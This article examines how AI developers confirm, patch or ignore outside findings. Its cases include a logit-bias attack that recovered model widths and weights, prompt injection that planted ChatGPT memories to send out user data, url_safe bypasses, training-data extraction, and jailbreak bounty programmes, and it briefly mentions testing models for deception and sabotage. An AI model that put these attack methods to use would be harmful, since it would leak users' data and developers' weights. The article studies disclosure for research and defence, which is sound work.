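Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the internal list of h numbers, W is a table of weights with h columns and one row per token, and z is the list of scores. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, but h, the model's width, is typically a few thousand at most. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns. Once a tester has lists from more than h different prompts, the extra ones are combinations of the others, so the tester can find h by counting the independent lists. The tester can also recover W from the lists, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

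Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, so the researchers reconstructed it from two options that many APIs offered. One returned log probabilities for the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers had checked the core of the method on six open models, whose widths are public. For five of them, the estimated width was off by at most one. For the smallest GPT-2, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

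OpenAI let the researchers try five of its models. They recovered the widths of three older ones (1,024, 2,048 and 1,536) for a dollar or two each, and the widths of two GPT-3.5 models for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers also extracted the entire last layer of the two oldest models, for $4 and $12, and found that it closely matched the real weights. The researchers then deleted the data.

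A faulty method would be unlikely to produce five exact widths, so OpenAI's check supports the researchers' explanation as well as their numbers. One author worked at OpenAI, which makes the check less independent, but another group found the same weakness at about the same time. The check does not show that the weakness was serious, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning this layer. The check also doesn't cover Google, which changed its API as well. The attack worked on APIs like the one for Google's PaLM-2, but the paper gives no recovered width for a Google model.

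Both companies adopted defences like those the researchers had suggested, though the paper does not specify which. All the suggestions have drawbacks. Removing logit bias would stop customers from using it to keep a model's answers within set limits or to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses. A milder defence forbids customers to use logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. A developer's willingness to accept such drawbacks is some evidence that it believes a finding, but that inference is unnecessary here because OpenAI had already confirmed the finding.

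In another suggested defence, the developer adds false dimensions to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is. The researchers made the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024. Such a patch could have misled anyone who retried the attack, because the attack would seem to work as before but give the wrong width.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. It had retired the other three models, so the paper could include their widths. A developer can confirm a result while keeping the sensitive part secret, and can allow that part to be published after retiring the product.

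### Rejected in May, fixed in September

ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about a user for later conversations. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security concern, according to his Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

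In June, he sent OpenAI a fuller demonstration, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app send everything the user typed and every answer to an outside server. This continued in all later conversations. OpenAI released a fix in September.

The attack relied on two weaknesses. A website could write to ChatGPT's memory, and the app could send data out by loading an image from an attacker's server. The fix closed only the second. Rehberger wrote that websites could still plant memories, and The Hacker News described the fix as closing the route for sending data out. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) still listed memory planting through websites among newly disclosed ChatGPT attacks.

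OpenAI's September 2024 fix closed, in one more app, a kind of image leak it had already acted on. Rehberger had reported the leak in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check on whether ChatGPT may display a given link or image. At first the check protected only the web version. The iPhone app stayed exposed, and the Android and macOS apps later launched with the same gap. The fix therefore reveals little about OpenAI's opinion of planted memories and is weak evidence that the company was admitting it had been wrong in May.

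Sometime in July, before the fix, the hidden instructions in Rehberger's demonstration stopped working. He found a way around whatever had changed and used it in the video he published. If he had retried only the original text, he could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem, which it did two months later.

### What counts as a bug

Rehberger's two reports described the same feature but fell into different categories. A security flaw normally lets someone cross a boundary the company has set, such as the one around another user's data, and an engineer can often restore that boundary with a specific change. Bad model behavior, such as relying on a false memory or giving a forbidden answer, doesn't necessarily cross such a boundary, and there may be no specific change that fixes it. A rejected ticket, like the one Google marked "Intended Behavior", therefore doesn't necessarily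 mean that the company doubts the finding.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harmful problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams both sort the reports and can move them between the safety and security programmes. Someone with a report like Rehberger's first one could now submit it to the safety programme, though OpenAI might still turn it down.

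| Kind of finding | How OpenAI's programmes treat it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hidden text takes over a user's AI agent and causes harm or leaks data | Safety programme, if it works at least half the time |
| Someone reaches data or features beyond their permissions | Security programme |
| A jailbreak that defeats the biology safeguards in general | Private programme for approved applicants |
| A jailbreak that produces rude language or easily found information | Out of scope |
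| Another flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy | Case by case |

Two of these conditions can exclude real findings. The first requires an agent attack to work at least half the time. An attack that works on 30% of attempts falls below that threshold, yet it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.7^10). The rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attack rejected under it may still work.

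Under the second condition, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" for flaws outside the listed categories. Many jailbreaks have no such remedy. A programme with this condition will tend to accept reports of the flaws that are easiest to fix, so a report it does not accept may describe a deeper weakness than an accepted one.

The rewards differ too. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The private biology programme pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a whole set of test questions. OpenAI (2026) doubled that reward in July, so it takes some jailbreaks seriously even though its public programme excludes them.

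Participants in the biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI could reproduce a jailbreak, pay for it and block it without the public learning anything. To outsiders, this would look the same as a patch for a finding the company had never confirmed.

Developers sometimes publish confirmation of outside findings in aggregate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, including some that outsiders had submitted to the company's bug bounty. Against the latest version of one of Anthropic's filters, most of the 28 almost never got through, but a few got through more than half the time, and the best did so in 92% to 100% of cases. Developers rarely tell the public in writing that known attacks still work, as Anthropic does here. The paper's averages don't show when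 Anthropic blocked any particular submission, or whether it did so because of the outsider's report.

Researchers can also have a finding confirmed through a contest. Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A prize shows that someone other than the researcher judged the attack a success, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer considers jailbreaks to be bugs.

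### One report with two answers

In January 2024, Dropbox reported two findings to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed one, the variant that extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other was that some very short requests kept the servers busy for a very long time.

In one test, Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to repeat a phrase endlessly. The request failed after ten minutes because an intermediate server timed out. When they streamed the API's answer, they received more than 10,700 tokens before the cut-off. That was about a third of what the model could produce at once, so they estimated that the full request might occupy OpenAI's servers for thirty minutes. An attacker could send many such requests to slow the service down or run up a company's bill.

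By 29 January, OpenAI had added its own time limit. Long requests now ended with a message from OpenAI's server recommending a lower cap on answer length. But the company did not confirm the finding as a bug.

OpenAI therefore changed its service after both findings but confirmed only one, and the changes alone would not have revealed which. The company may have regarded slow requests as ordinary use that customers should limit with an existing setting, as the error message implies. A time limit is also sensible on any busy server, even one that has never been attacked. The change supports Dropbox's claim that the requests ran for a long time, which the timings had already established, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI considered them a security problem.

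### A warning that looked like a new rule

In early December 2023, days after researchers reported that ChatGPT could leak training data, the chatbot began to flag requests to repeat a word forever. The headline of 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* called such requests a terms of service violation, and a line beneath it called the technique "now banned by OpenAI".

The written rules had not changed. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes the warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin checked the terms and found no ban on repetition, only one on "automated or programmatic" extraction of data. *ChatGPT will take serious offense* (Chakravarti, 2023) reported on 6 December that OpenAI had last updated its rules in March. ChatGPT had also shown an error message when asked to repeat the word "dog"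 505 times, although such a request hardly amounts to data theft.

OpenAI had therefore changed the product's response and left its policy unchanged. The warning may have been a stock message attached to a filter like the one Dropbox later got past. The ban on automated extraction can't have been a response to the leak, because the ban dates from March and the researchers first noticed the leak in July.

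Suppose OpenAI had added a clause against endless repetition that week. The clause would have shown that the company knew about such requests and wanted grounds to act against people who made them. It would not have shown why. OpenAI might have believed the requests leaked training data, or wanted to stop them from tying up its servers. A company can also ban attempts it expects to fail.

A developer can add a clause to its policy with little effort, so the clause is weak evidence that the developer believes the outside finding, just as an easy patch would be. The clause is more informative if it bans something customers valued, or if it describes an unusual act that only a recent private report had mentioned. Anyone who draws such an inference should compare dated copies of the policy, since journalists and users can mistake an error message for a new rule, as happened here.

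### Reports that nobody answers

The word "acknowledge" can cause a similar confusion. On 10 December 2024, the security firm Tenable sent OpenAI a way around url_safe, the check that OpenAI had introduced after Rehberger's first report. OpenAI acknowledged receiving the report the same day, but that did not confirm the finding was real. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* then lists six requests for updates over the next twelve weeks and only one response, in which OpenAI added another person to the conversation. The bypass still worked when Tenable published.

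Rehberger had meanwhile published a similar bypass, which Tenable learned of only after sending its own report. Two independent findings of the same gap are strong evidence that it exists, and OpenAI's silence weakens that evidence very little.

Tenable had trouble submitting its second report, which described how comments on ordinary websites could plant and steal ChatGPT memories. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI repeatedly referred the firm to its bounty page, which Tenable said it could not use. An OpenAI employee then told Tenable that the firm already had the right address. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December. By mid-March 2025, ten months after OpenAI had closed Rehberger's ticket on planted memories, Tenable had asked for news six times and the flaw was still unpatched.

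Other developers leave reports open too. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* described an attack that made xAI's chatbot leak users' chats. The attack still worked on the day of publication, although xAI had known about it since June. The article argues that language models can't solve the root causes of prompt injection. If that is right, xAI could have fully believed the report and still had no lasting fix.

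Bayes' rule shows why a developer's confirmation of a finding deserves much more weight than its silence. Suppose a developer confirms 20% of the real findings it receives and mistakenly confirms 0.5% of the false ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.005 = 40, which raises the probability that a finding is real from 0.5 to 0.98. Silence has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.995, or about 0.80, which lowers that probability only from 0.5 to 0.45.

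Developers have fair reasons for answering so few reports. Garland (2026) explains in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that large technology companies complain of a flood of badly researched reports written with AI, which makes real vulnerabilities harder to find. Time spent on invented flaws delays answers to real ones. Developers who confirm an attack before a fix exists also show criminals that it is worth copying. This risk matters most for weaknesses such as prompt injection, where the fix may be a long way off.

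These are good reasons to withhold details and reply late, but weaker reasons never to state a result, because "reproduced and fixed" or "not reproduced" is little help to an attacker once a patch is out. OpenAI has published such a status for at least one report, the leak between users that it marked as accepted and fixed.

### Confirmation from inside the company

Developers also confirm findings in documents they write on their own schedule, such as system cards, which they publish with new models to describe how the models were tested. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one example from July 2026, when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with recent OpenAI models and its pre-release versions.

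Comparisons like this record what outsiders would otherwise have to work out from repeated tests. But the developer chooses the testers and edits the card, and most of the testing takes place before release. A system card is therefore unlikely to explain why a jailbreak stopped working three months after release. The next model's card might mention the jailbreak if the developer thinks it relevant.

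Dated incident reports, like Anthropic's accounts of its faults in 2025 and 2026, are better suited to that purpose. But developers mostly write them about problems that many customers have noticed, and a jailbreak known only to one researcher and one ticket handler doesn't create the same pressure to publish a report.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its employees have. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The evaluators are meant to see this material and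 report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust its judgement.

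OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

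OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the planned investigations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

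These assessments are broad reviews of risk and of the companies' own tests, and none of the work described above involves checking individual reports from outside researchers. An evaluator with access to the logs and filters could check such reports fairly easily. It could look up whether a filter or a new model version made a demonstration stop working, run the researcher's unpublished variants against the patched system, and publish only whether the weakness remained. The developer could then keep the details of the patch private, and the researcher would not have to infer them from refusals.
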